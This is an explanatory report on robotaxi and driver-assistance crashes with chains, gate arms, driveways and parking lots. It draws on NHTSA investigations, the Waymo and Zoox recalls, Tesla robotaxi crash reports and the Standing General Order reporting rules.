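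### The investigation and the recall

NHTSA opened investigation PE24016 on 13 May 2024 with a list of 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, from a fleet of about 444 cars. The incidents involved gates, chains, parked vehicles, construction zones and driving in opposing lanes. Ten days later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) listed 31 incidents, including the Phoenix pole collision. The agency wrote that several cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

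The letter asked Waymo to explain the system's decision-making in each incident. It also asked for video of each collision, starting 30 seconds before contact, alongside a rendering of the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. An engineer could probably tell from this whether a car had failed to detect a chain or had detected it and kept going.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the 16 collisions either to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the system's response afterwards. Waymo did not say how many collisions belonged to each group, and it marked the form's space for the cause of the defect "NR", for not reported.

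NHTSA had listed seven of the collisions, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. Waymo said it had identified chains and gates as a weakness before the investigation began, and that it was working on updates. The last of these updates came out on 7 November 2024 and had reached every car by 26 December. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 1 May 2025, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". The recall changed nothing on the cars, which already had the update. Waymo said the new software had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but it gave no figure and did not say whether it had retrained any neural network.

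NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action. It cited its analysis of the data and Waymo's two recalls, one for the pole and one for chains and gates, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then the agency had 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*), but those totals cover every kind of behaviour investigated. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a law firm's summary, says NHTSA found "no systemic safety violations", which goes further than the reasons the agency cited. By the end of June, Waymo had reported at least three collisions between updated cars and chains or barrier arms.

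### Chains after the update

Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* republishes reports that companies have filed with NHTSA. Six of these reports describe a Waymo car hitting a chain in 2025.

| Month | City | Local time | Speed | Where the chain hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Tempe | 10:13 a.m. | 2 mph | Across a lot entrance |
| April | Phoenix | 7:21 a.m. | 5 mph | Across a lot entrance |
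| May | Tempe | 3:12 a.m. | 4 mph | Between sections of a lot |
| June | Los Angeles | 2:13 a.m. | 2 mph | Between sections of a lot |
| June | Los Angeles | 12:18 a.m. | 7 mph | Between sections of a lot |
| September | Austin | 10:37 a.m. | 8 mph | At the exit from a group of lots |

These are six separate events, since each has a different NHTSA incident identifier. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency assigns these identifiers so that readers can spot duplicate reports.

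Half of the collisions happened between midnight and 3:15 a.m. Darkness makes a chain harder to see in a camera image, though it makes little difference to lidar. The hour could also matter because owners often close off part of a lot at night, and a map made during the day would show drivable pavement where the chain hangs. But the other three collisions happened in daylight.

None of the reports mentions the car braking for the chain. In Tempe in May, according to Waymo, the front driver's side of the car hit the chain as the car turned into the lot. Waymo reported that in the faster Los Angeles collision the car also turned off the street and hit the chain, while in the slower one it was already driving through the lot. In Austin, the car had crossed several lots before it reached the chain at the exit, and Waymo listed the University of Texas police as investigating. These accounts fit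 a failure to detect the chain, but the reports are only a paragraph long and may leave out any braking.

The damage was slight. In the April collision in Tempe, Waymo reported damage to the car and to the metal pole that held the chain. In the Phoenix case, Waymo learned of the damaged chain only on 26 June, at least eight weeks after the car had hit it. If a car can hit a chain at 5 mph and its operator files no report until someone finds the damage, other light collisions have probably gone unreported.

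### Barrier arms and moving gates

Barrier arms are thicker than chains, and in several collisions the car had clearly responded to the arm before driving into it. Waymo reported that in July 2025, a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed arm at a lot entrance, then moved forward at 2 mph and hit it. In June 2025, according to Waymo, another car in the city stopped for an arm at an exit. The car began to move after the arm opened, but the arm closed again and the car continued into it at 1 mph.

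The car in the July collision stopped first, so it seems unlikely that it simply failed to detect the arm. It may have lost track of the arm at close range, or predicted that the arm was about to rise. It may also have moved because it had been stopped too long. Any driverless car needs some way to get moving again after a long stop, and MIT's Talos had a timer in 2007 that relaxed its rules when the car made no progress. Waymo has not said which of these happened.

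A more common mistake was following another vehicle through a gate. Waymo reported that in Atlanta in April 2025, a gate arm rose for the car ahead and came down on the Waymo behind it. Waymo had reported a similar collision in Los Angeles in December 2024, while it was still installing the new software. In Scottsdale in June 2026, Waymo reported that one of its cars followed an SUV and kept going as two gate arms came down.

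Many parking barriers open for one vehicle at a time, and the arm may come down before a cautious car gets past it. A car 4.7 metres long takes more than five seconds to pass under an arm at 2 mph, but about two seconds at 5 mph. Driving slowly therefore makes a collision with the arm more likely, although it reduces the damage. A human driver who knows how such barriers work would wait for the arm to close and then take a ticket.

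Swinging gates need prediction too, although they are not road users. A grid made from current measurements is good enough for planning a path past a wall, but not past a 4-metre gate that is starting to open, because the end of the gate will travel 6.3 metres through space that is now empty.

Waymo reported that in Tempe in October 2025, one of its cars was waiting at the kerb for a passenger when a gate began to swing out towards it. The car pulled forward, but the gate struck its rear right side and the car had to be towed. Waymo also reported that in Atlanta the next month, a car stopped for a closed gate in the rain, then crept forward at 1 mph as the gate opened towards it.

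Waymo's cars seem to have become more careful around gates. Before the update, Waymo reported that one tried to enter an apartment complex in Scottsdale at 10 mph while the gate was closing. It reported similar collisions at 8 mph in Los Angeles and at 10 mph at a residential community in Scottsdale. None of the 2025 and 2026 collisions with arms or swinging gates happened above 5 mph. There are few cases, though, and there was already one slow collision in August 2024. Waymo reported that the car steered away from a closing gate and slowed to 1 mph, but the gate still touched a sensor.

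### The gate track in Chandler

Waymo reported that two of its cars were damaged in Chandler, Arizona, when they drove through an open sliding gate and their undersides struck the raised track it runs along. The first was traveling at 9 mph in May 2025, and the second at 10 mph in June. Tow trucks took both away. The reports have different incident identifiers, vehicle identifiers, months and times of day, so the second is not a duplicate.

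The addresses are blacked out, but both cars were heading east through a gate opening in a parking lot, which suggests they hit the same track. If so, Waymo had about a month to mark the track on its map or keep cars away from it. Waymo had begun changing its maps on the day of the pole collision.

The car had to judge whether its underside would clear a metal track on the ground. A gate or chain detector would not have helped, because the gate was open. Speed also matters, because when the front wheels drop off the far side of the track, the springs compress and can lower the underside just as the track passes beneath it.

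A self-driving car also needs to check for clearance above its roof. Waymo reported that in Los Angeles in February 2026, one of its cars pulled out from under a covered driveway and its roof sensor hit a clearance bar, which hangs down to warn drivers of tall vehicles about a low ceiling.

### Collisions per mile

The new collisions don't by themselves contradict Waymo's claim of a large reduction, because its cars were driving much more. NHTSA estimated that 3,067 cars had the same generation of the system in January 2026, about seven times as many as when PE24016 began.

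Crash counts can be compared fairly only if they were reported under the same rule. Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts. Since then, they have had to report a minor crash only if it causes a certain amount of property damage. The first half of 2025 falls almost entirely under the old rule. Platform Aeronaut's copies include seven collisions with chains or barrier arms in those six months, five with chains and two with arms. This count excludes the gate track, which is a different kind of obstacle.

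Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. It had 16 collisions up to the end of 2024 and seven in the first half of 2025. The table shows three possible ways to divide the miles between those two periods.

| Miles before 2025 | Miles in early 2025 | Miles per collision before | Miles per collision after | Fall in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 60 million | 2.5 million | 8.6 million | 71% |
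| 50 million | 50 million | 3.1 million | 7.1 million | 56% |
| 60 million | 40 million | 3.8 million | 5.7 million | 34% |

The update probably helped, since the rate falls in every row, but the evidence is thin. If the miles were split equally and the true rate had not changed, seven or fewer of the 23 collisions would fall in the second period about 5% of the time. Three more collisions in early 2025 would raise that to 16%. The count may well be missing some, because Platform Aeronaut includes only reports whose partial vehicle number matches a car it tracks.

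In the second half of 2025, Waymo cars had at least four more such collisions, with one arm, one chain and two swinging gates. Waymo also reported that a car hit a movable barrier while turning in a lot in Daly City, which could count as a fifth. NHTSA said Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week, so four collisions would mean one per 13 million miles. Some of that improvement may come from the new reporting rule. IIHS, the US insurers' safety institute, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot used to count as a crash, and that even a light impact can pass the damage threshold because driverless cars carry expensive sensors.

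Miles driven are also an imperfect measure of how often Waymo's cars meet barriers, because most miles have no gate. If Waymo began serving more apartment complexes and shopping centres in 2025, its cars met more barriers per mile and the software improved more than the table suggests, but if Waymo began avoiding gated lots, the software improved less. Waymo could show which happened by publishing how often its cars pass a gate or a chain.

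### Permission to enter private property

Owners put up gates to control who comes in, so a car must do more than avoid hitting them. In its second letter to Waymo, in June 2024, NHTSA listed "unauthorized driving on private properties" among the behaviours under investigation. By that standard, a car that drives through an open gate without permission has failed even if it hits nothing. One incident on the agency's earlier list concerned a car's behaviour in a postal service parking lot.

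NHTSA asked Waymo how it chose which private properties to map, how its cars detect and classify gated or private land, and how it makes sure the cars are allowed to drive there. It also asked for map files showing the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD), with every change since March 2020 and the reason for it. The answers were due on 6 August 2024 and do not appear to be public. Even a published reply may contain little information, as NHTSA's public copy of Waymo's response to a different investigation in 2026 includes questions with nothing written after the word "Response".

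In the crash reports for all of the 2025 collisions with chains, arms and gates, Waymo stated that the car was within its operational design domain (ODD). Waymo had therefore counted these lots and gated entrances as places its cars could handle.

They also suggest that Waymo sometimes sent cars to places they could not reliably enter. In April 2024, in Paradise Valley, Arizona, a passenger's pickup point was behind a barrier arm. Waymo reported that the car stopped outside, waited while an SUV came out, and then drove in, and the arm came down on it. The passenger may have had every right to invite a taxi in, but the car apparently had no code or ticket of its own and went in while the barrier was open for the SUV.

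Waymo's cars could treat every such gate as closed, even when the arm is up, unless the owner has agreed to let them in and given them a way to open it. Passengers at other gated complexes would have to walk to the entrance. This rule would have kept the car out in Paradise Valley but would not have helped at the Los Angeles exit in June 2025, where the car was already inside and had to pass the arm to leave.

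## Driveways and the Zoox recall of 2025

A driveway can lead to a collision even when the driving system stays on the street. On the afternoon of 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, owned by Amazon, was heading east in the right lane of a Las Vegas street. A car began to cross in front of it from the right, apparently to turn left. According to Zoox's crash report, the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind it. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit its left front corner.

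The robotaxi steered right, which was safe only if the other car kept moving. The car stopped in the shoulder lane, so the robotaxi would probably have missed it by staying in its own lane.

According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the defect could occur when a Zoox vehicle was travelling faster than 40 mph (64 km/h) and another vehicle edged out of a driveway at a right angle to the road, then stopped. The software might make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would continue into the lane, and plan a path that left too little time to correct the mistake. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including driverless robotaxis and converted test cars with human drivers.

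| April 2025 | What Zoox did |
|---|---|
| 8 | Paused all driverless operations after the crash |
| 10 | Found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and resumed driving on slower routes |
| 11 | Confirmed the cause, wrote a software update and began testing it |
| 13 | Reported the crash to NHTSA |
| 15 | Approved the update through its safety process |
| 16–17 | Updated every vehicle on public roads and resumed all operations |
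| 17 and 23 | Held the safety committee meetings that led to the recall |

Zoox did not disclose what the update changed. It had a version ready to test three days after the crash, which suggests that it added a rule or changed a setting rather than spending a long time collecting driveway recordings. But it could also have retrained a network in that time if it already had many such recordings.

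### Conflicting accounts of the crash

Zoox's descriptions differ on how the other car moved. The recall report refers to vehicles that "creep forward", and NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), describes a vehicle that "slowly approaches". But Zoox's public statement, quoted in James's *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (2025), describes a car "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. The crash report mentions an abrupt stop but not a driveway.

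A car that comes out of a driveway fast has less room to stop, so it is more reasonable to predict that it will continue. If the car was creeping, a confident prediction was much harder to justify. Both descriptions could be true if the car crept to the edge of the road and then lurched forward.

The recall report also states that there were no injuries. In June 2025, Zoox updated its crash report to add that the other driver had claimed neck, back and wrist pain.

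The crash report lists the robotaxi's speed as 11 mph, although the defect occurs only above 40 mph. The 11 mph figure is probably the speed at or near impact, after hard braking, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the crash data, defines it as the speed "at the time of the incident".

Suppose the robotaxi began braking at 40 mph and slowed by 7 metres per second every second. It would need 22.8 metres to stop, and when it had slowed to 11 mph it would still need another 1.7 metres. Braking a tenth of a second earlier would have prevented the collision. The real braking was less steady, but the example shows how small a delay from the wrong prediction could have caused it.

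### Why cars creep out of driveways

A driver's eyes are about 2 metres behind the front bumper. If a hedge runs up to the edge of a 2-metre-wide pavement, the driver can't see along the road until the bumper reaches the kerb. Drivers therefore creep out, look, and stop if something is coming. To other road users, this looks almost the same as the start of a turn.

A car creeping at 2 metres per second can stop in 67 centimetres with fairly firm braking. Until it begins to brake, its speed and position give little indication of whether it will stop or pull out. A robotaxi travelling at 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop with hard braking, so it can often wait to see what the car does. At 45 mph it needs about 29 metres, so it has to choose a plan while the car could still do either. This may be why Zoox found the problem only at higher speeds.

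Knowing that the car is in a driveway helps, because most drivers in that position wait for a gap. The effect of this knowledge can be written as

odds of pulling out = prior odds × P(motion | pulls out) / P(motion | stops),

where the prior odds come from what cars usually do in such a place, and the fraction measures how strongly the observed motion favours one outcome. Suppose that one car in ten pulls out in front of approaching traffic, and that a steady creep is three times as common among cars that pull out as among those that stop. The odds are then 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%. A model with no information about the place might start from even odds and reach 75%. Neither estimate would justify steering into the space that the car is about to leave.

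Prediction software usually learns from recordings how often cars pull out, and the choice of recordings can distort what it learns. Waymo picked the scenes in its public motion dataset for interactions such as merges and unprotected turns, which makes the dataset more useful for research. But if cars pull out more often in these scenes than in ordinary traffic, a model trained on them may overestimate how often they do. Zoox has its own data and has not published how often cars in its recordings creep forward and then stop.

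The Las Vegas crash began with a prediction error, but a more cautious planner might still have avoided it by choosing a response that was safe whether the other car stopped or continued, such as braking early and staying in lane. Zoox's later recalls concerned different problems. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covered 332 vehicles that could cross lane lines unnecessarily near intersections, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covered 105 robotaxis that might not detect heavy smoke.

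### Driveways on maps

Many prediction models use mapped lanes as a list of places a car might go. This works at a side street, where the map shows each permitted turn. A car in an unmapped driveway has no lane to follow, so the model has to rely on the car's motion.

*Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) describes one solution. Its model makes forecasts that follow mapped lanes and adds others that extend the car's current motion. The model gave the motion-based forecast a probability of 2% in an example where a lane explained the car's movement well, and 27% where the lane explained it poorly. The extra forecasts cover cars that leave the mapped lanes, but for a car creeping out of a driveway, they would predict that it continues into the road.

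The maps in Waymo's motion dataset originally had no driveways. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps. Waymo added driveway labels in March 2023. Its dataset description calls them "entrances to driveways", which suggests that they mark where cars may join or leave the street and not the whole route to a garage. Such labels are enough for a model to predict that a car may pull out, but they are little help for parking in the driveway.

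Other formats handle driveways differently. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) lists the nuPlan dataset's map layers, none of which is for driveways. OpenDRIVE, a format for describing roads in simulators, has a special kind of junction for them. ASAM's *Virtual junctions*, part of the format's documentation, explains how to use it to attach a driveway or parking lot entrance without cutting the main road. Ordinary junctions would split a street with 40 separate driveways into 41 short roads.

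Driveways missing from the map can cause wrong forecasts. *SHARP* (2026) presents a prediction model and some of its failures on Argoverse 2, another public dataset. In one, a car turns into a driveway that the map doesn't show. According to the paper, inadequate map data, such as missing driveways, often contributes to failures. But two of its other examples would be hard to predict even with a perfect map. In one, a waiting car turns right with no earlier sign that it will, and in the other, a car stops for a reason outside the recorded data.

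*Argoverse 2* (2023) may make such omissions more harmful because it encouraged methods that use the network of lanes "as a strong prior", meaning a strong starting assumption about where cars will go. This assumption is useful on most streets, but it can mislead a model about a car heading for an unmapped driveway.

Measurements of how much driveway labels alone improve forecasts are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns maps in general. *Exploring Navigation Maps for Learning-Based Motion Prediction* (2023) compares versions of one model with a detailed map, a simpler navigation map and no map. In one selected scene, the version without a map missed a turn that the other two predicted. In another, the version with the navigation map also missed a turn, possibly because the side road met the main road at a sharp angle. The researchers found only two clear failures of this second kind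 in more than 400 scenes, but these examples involved turns on roads, and the paper gives no separate score for driveways.

Comparing a model's results before and after Waymo's 2023 update would not settle the question either, because the update also added lidar data and extended the map coverage in one of the dataset's file formats. A fair test would be to train the same model twice on the new version, with and without the driveway labels, and score it only on cars that enter or leave driveways.

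Labels also create a risk if the software relies on them too much. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) points out that many models assign probabilities to a car's movements but treat the map as certain. If the map contains a false turn, the forecast may be "confident yet incorrect". This resembles Zoox's description of its defect, although Zoox did not say that a map error was involved.

### Turning into a driveway

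The map matters even more when the self-driving car itself has to use the driveway. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes NOMAD, a method for training a driving policy in simulation from a city's map. In testing, cars placed in parking lots or access areas missing from the map behaved erratically. The policy relied on lanes and road boundaries to determine where it could drive.

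In another of NOMAD's failures, poor maps led to poor training data, although the two are separate explanations for most failures in non-road areas. The maps did not mark kerbside parking, so the software that generated practice scenes could not put parked cars in realistic places. Training therefore included too few parked cars, and the policy later became so cautious around them that it failed to reach its goal in time.

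A driveway also breaks several rules that work well on streets, such as the rule that the kerb marks the edge of the drivable surface. At a driveway, the kerb drops to a low lip. Rows of lidar pulses 0.2 degrees apart are about 5 cm apart at 15 metres, so a 12 cm kerb reflects at least two rows, while a 2 cm lip usually reflects none. The car can identify the opening by the missing kerb, but a parked car or a pile of leaves may hide the kerb on either side.

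A car entering a driveway has to cross the pavement behind the dropped kerb. If its software treats all pavement as forbidden, the car can't reach the house, but if pavement counts as ordinary drivable ground, the car may stop there and block pedestrians. The planner needs a separate category for ground that the car may cross but should not wait on.

Slopes can confuse both the sensors and the planner. On a driveway that rises by 20%, the ground 5 metres up the slope is a metre higher than the ground at the bottom. A simple grid that assumes flat ground could mark this as a wall. The top of the slope may be a real obstacle, because the underside of the car can scrape where the ramp meets a level garage floor. For a car with wheelbase L and ground clearance h, the largest sudden change of slope that it can cross is roughly

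2 × arctan(2h / L).

A car with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres and 14 cm of clearance has a breakover angle of 11.0 degrees. A 20% ramp has an angle of 11.3 degrees, so the car's underside would just touch the top of the ramp where it meets level ground. As with the gate track in Chandler, the planner has to account for the shape of the ground between the wheels as well as under them.

Finding the right driveway is a separate problem. According to Wazopedia, the editing guide for the navigation app Waze, drivers may get an arrival message 200 feet (about 60 metres) or more from a house. The guide tells editors who map a long driveway to mark the house itself, because navigating to the street number would still end the trip at the driveway's entrance. A human driver can look for the house from there, but a driverless car needs a precise destination and a path to it.

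A small error in position can also send the car to the wrong house. If two 3-metre-wide driveways lie side by side, a 3-metre error puts the car's destination in the neighbour's driveway. The ground there is just as flat and empty, so a check for obstacles would not catch the mistake.

Shared entrances make this harder. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Tag:service=driveway* defines a driveway as a minor road leading to a specific property, whatever its surface or condition. It notes one exception, the "pipestem", a driveway that gives access to another roadway. Software that assumes each house has its own driveway could stop too early or block the way for everyone else.

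A car turning left into a driveway in the United States has to give way twice within a few metres, first to oncoming traffic and then to people on the pavement. If it checks only the traffic before turning, it may have to stop for a child while the back of the car is still in the oncoming lane. It should therefore wait until both the lane and the pavement are clear.

A driverless car leaving a driveway usually has to give way to everyone. If a hedge hides the road from its sensors, the car has to creep forward and be ready to stop. A well-designed driverless car would therefore often move like the car that Zoox's software was supposed to predict.

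### Consumer cars that drive door to door

Some private cars now attempt the whole trip, including the driveway. Version 13 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), released in late 2024, let drivers turn the system on while the car was parked. Version 14 followed in October 2025, and its release notes list a parking lot, the street, a driveway, a parking garage and the kerbside as arrival options. In China, companies including Li Auto, Huawei, XPeng and Xiaomi introduced similar features in 2024 and 2025, under names that translate as "parking space to parking space".

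An arrival option removes some of the guesswork. A driver who selects "driveway" has told the car not to stop on the street, and has presumably decided that it may enter the property. The car still has to find the correct driveway, check the pavement and choose where to stop. If the owner's other car is parked there, the arriving car also has to determine whether the remaining space is long enough.

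All of these features launched as Level 2 assistance. The driver supervises from inside the car, which is easier than supervising Summon by phone, but the margins are still small. A car 1.9 metres wide has 55 cm on each side in a 3-metre driveway. At 5 mph, it travels 2.7 metres during a reaction time of 1.2 seconds. If it is pointing 10 degrees off course, it drifts 47 cm sideways, most of the gap, before the driver begins to brake.

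Owners' videos of successful arrivals show what these systems can do, but are poor evidence of how often the systems fail. If an owner recorded 20 arrivals, a system that failed on 14% of arrivals would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes, even if each arrival were an independent test. Arrivals at the same house also vary less than arrivals at 20 different driveways, and owners may be more likely to post unusually good or bad results.

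A useful test would use one software version at many homes and count every attempt, including those where the driver took over. It would also record why the driver took over, since a cautious driver may brake before it is clear whether the car would have hit anything. Testers would repeat it over time, because a system can suddenly fail in a familiar place, as Xiaomi's parking function did.

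## Robotaxi crash reports from parking lots

NHTSA requires robotaxi companies to report even minor crashes, so a robotaxi's scrape in a parking lot is much more likely to be made public than a scrape involving a privately owned car. But Tesla, which launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first withheld its written accounts of crashes as confidential. When Electrek covered a crash from September 2025, the public data showed only that the car had hit a "fixed object" in a parking lot in partly cloudy weather. In early 2026, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* described the five latest crashes only as collisions with another vehicle or a fixed object.

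The accounts Tesla released in spring 2026 show that the fixed object was a chain. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists all 17 crashes. Every car had a safety monitor on board. In eight crashes someone else ran into the robotaxi, and in two a remote human operator was driving it. In the other seven, the robotaxi was driving itself when it hit something. Three of those seven happened in a parking lot or an alley.

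### The robotaxis' own errors

At 1:25 a.m. in Austin, a robotaxi with one passenger waited in the centre turn lane of a five-lane road until both oncoming lanes were clear. It then turned left into a parking lot and, at 6 mph, hit a chain hanging at the entrance, according to Tesla's *Report 13781-11687*. Tesla did not mention any braking or any action by the safety monitor.

At 6 mph a car can stop in about 70 centimetres, so even a late detection would have prevented the collision. But if the chain hung 3 metres behind the kerb, a 4.8-metre car that stopped just short of it would have left nearly 2 metres of its tail in the oncoming lane. To avoid blocking that lane, the car needed to detect the chain before it left the turn lane, from at least 10 metres away. This is difficult for cameras at night, because the headlights point along the road until the car turns and light up the entrance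 only in the last few metres.

The crash looks like a perception error, but Tesla gave no cause. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. A lack of lidar is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Waymo's cars have both cameras and lidar and still hit at least six chains in 2025.

In January 2026, another Tesla robotaxi was reversing into an empty space at 2 mph when its right rear tyre touched the corner of a kerb (*Report 13781-13646*). Human drivers often do the same without reporting it. A small planning error can cause this kind of contact. If a car backing into a perpendicular space starts its turn 20 centimetres too early or too late, its whole path shifts 20 centimetres to one side, and it may have only 35 centimetres to spare. A perception error is just as plausible, since a low kerb beside a rear wheel is hard for a car's cameras to see.

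The alley crash happened in the same month. According to Tesla's account, which Alvarez reproduces, a robotaxi found an alley blocked, began to reverse out, and backed into a wooden electrical pole at 1 mph. Waymo's 2024 Phoenix crash also involved a pole in an alley, but that car was moving forward to pull over, while the Tesla had presumably not planned to reverse out. Like pulling over, backing out of a blocked alley is a small part of most trips and easy to leave out of tests.

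Objects on private land can also stick out into the street. In October 2025, a robotaxi driving past a house at 18 mph caught its side mirror on the hitch of a trailer parked in the driveway. The ground below the hitch was ordinary road surface, so the car had to detect a narrow object at mirror height to avoid it, as with a gate arm.

Another Tesla collision from 2026 resembles these parking lot failures, although it happened at a street corner. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* describes a video that a frequent user of the Austin service posted in August. A robotaxi turning right at a large intersection drove into an area that bollards had closed off to protect pedestrians. It stopped there for several seconds, then tried to drive out between two bollards and hit them.

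The car made at least two errors, though the video does not show what its software had detected. It first treated ground reserved for pedestrians as drivable, which could have been a fault in its perception or its map. The bollards had stood there since at least February 2024, so a recent change to the street cannot explain this error. The car then chose a gap that was too narrow. If its cameras had detected the bollards by then, this was a planning error, and a person with the same view would probably have reversed or called for help.

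Other fleets have similar trouble with thin barriers. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analyses reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In 106 of the crashes, a driverless car drove forward into an object, an animal, a pedestrian or a parked vehicle. About 12% of these crashes involved chains, cables or ropes, and about 10% involved automatic gate arms. Another 13% involved speed bumps or other impacts to the car's underside.

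### Cars that reverse into robotaxis

The most common danger to a robotaxi in a parking lot may be a human driver backing up. In September 2025, a Tesla robotaxi was driving through an Austin lot at 6 mph when a car backed toward it out of an entry-only aisle. The robotaxi slowed and steered left, but the car kept coming and hit its right side (*Report 13781-11784*). In June 2026, another robotaxi stopped behind an SUV in a lot, and the SUV backed into its front (*Report 13781-15342*). That month in Dallas, a robotaxi was parked on the right side of an alley when a car parked to its right backed into it (*Report 13781-15808*).

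The human driver made the main error in all three. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a companion analysis from NHTSA, reports the same pattern across the industry. In 191 of 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles with automated driving systems, something else, usually another vehicle, backed into the automated one. The automated vehicle backed into another vehicle in only ten. These figures include crashes on streets as well as in parking lots.

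A robotaxi can still make such a crash more likely by where it stops. In one account Espeland quotes, a robotaxi had stopped in a lot with its hazard lights on to pick up a rider when a car backed out of a parking space beside it and hit its side. Passengers often want to get in near the shop door or a friend's parked car, so the robotaxi may block an occupied space. The Dallas robotaxi also seems to have parked where the other car needed room to leave. The other driver should have looked, but a better stopping place would have removed the danger.

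Once the other car starts moving, the robotaxi may not have time to escape. A car that starts 2 metres away and reverses at 1 metre per second arrives in two seconds. To get out of the way, a robotaxi 4.8 metres long may have to move its own length. Accelerating from a standstill at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 seconds to do that, even if the software reacts at once and the aisle ahead is empty. Sounding the horn is quicker and needs no space.

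Leaving a larger gap also helps. Drivers looking for a space often pass one, stop and back up, so an SUV that stops in a parking aisle is more likely to reverse than one that stops at a red light. If the SUV reverses at the same speed, waiting 5 metres behind it instead of 2 gives both parties three more seconds to react. Espeland quotes another account in which a safety driver took over and reversed away from a car that was backing up, but the car still hit the robotaxi.

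### What the Standing General Order requires

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires these reports. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies to crashes on a "publicly accessible road" if the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A crash is a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any injury or property damage. The other conditions depend on whether the system is an automated driving system (ADS), as in a robotaxi, or Level 2 assistance, such as Tesla's Summon.

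| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Any vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |
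| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The $1,000 threshold therefore makes no difference when a robotaxi damages a chain or a gate. Tesla had to report its car's contact with the kerb if the contact caused any damage, however cheap the repair. The amendment should have had little effect on counts of chain and gate collisions, so it is a weak explanation for the lower rate of them that Waymo reported in the second half of 2025.

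The amendment does make robotaxis look worse in another way, even if they drive exactly as before. Suppose robotaxis are in 100 minor parking lot crashes, and another vehicle hits the robotaxi in 90 of them. Under the old rule, companies had to report all 100, and robotaxis did the hitting in 10%. If 60 of the 90 cause less than $1,000 of damage, companies now have to report only 40 crashes, and the share rises to 25%.

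The table also shows why Tesla had reported no Summon crashes when NHTSA opened its investigation in January 2025. The version of the order then in force, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), also required reports of Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. But none of the 97 Summon crashes that NHTSA eventually counted involved an injury, an airbag or a tow truck. Unless one of the cars struck a person without hurting them, Tesla had nothing to report, even if every parking lot counted as a road.

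If a robotaxi had scraped the same bollard, Tesla would have filed a report. Comparing Tesla's robotaxi filings with its Summon filings would therefore make Summon look flawless.

### Whether a lot is a publicly accessible road

NHTSA does not define "publicly accessible road" in the order. In its guide to the data under the previous version, NHTSA lists "Parking Lot" as a type of roadway and defines it as an area for parking vehicles, "including a publicly accessible road within a dedicated parking area". This implies that at least some driving lanes in parking lots are covered. But in the choices for a vehicle's movement, the guide gives parking lots and driveways as examples of a "non-roadway" from which a car may enter traffic.

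In practice, companies report crashes in lots that the public can use. Tesla reported the crashes involving the chain, the kerb and the reversing cars. Waymo reported a collision between a passenger car and one of its own cars, which was stopped in an indoor parking structure. Companies have good reason to report when in doubt, because the civil penalty can reach $27,874 per violation per day. A crash in a company depot that is closed to the public seems to fall outside the order, but a crash in a private driveway or gated garage is harder to classify. Two companies could interpret the phrase differently and report different crash counts for the same driving.

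Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, give the best available count by place, which they made by reading the reports on highly automated vehicles for July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents and judged that 88 of them (9.0%) had happened off public roads, in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways. The count combines Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other operators. It measures how often companies filed reports from such places, which may differ from how often crashes happened there.

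### What the coded fields miss

Tesla's reports show how misleading it can be to count crashes by the codes that companies select on NHTSA's form, though doing so would be quicker. The table covers the five reports described above for which Tesla's full set of codes is available.

| Month | Place in Tesla's account | Roadway code | Code for the robotaxi's movement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
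| September 2025 | Lot entrance | Parking Lot | Making Left Turn | Robotaxi hit a chain |
| September 2025 | Parking lot | Intersection | Proceeding Straight | Car reversed into robotaxi |
| January 2026 | Parking lot | Parking Lot | Backing | Robotaxi hit a kerb |
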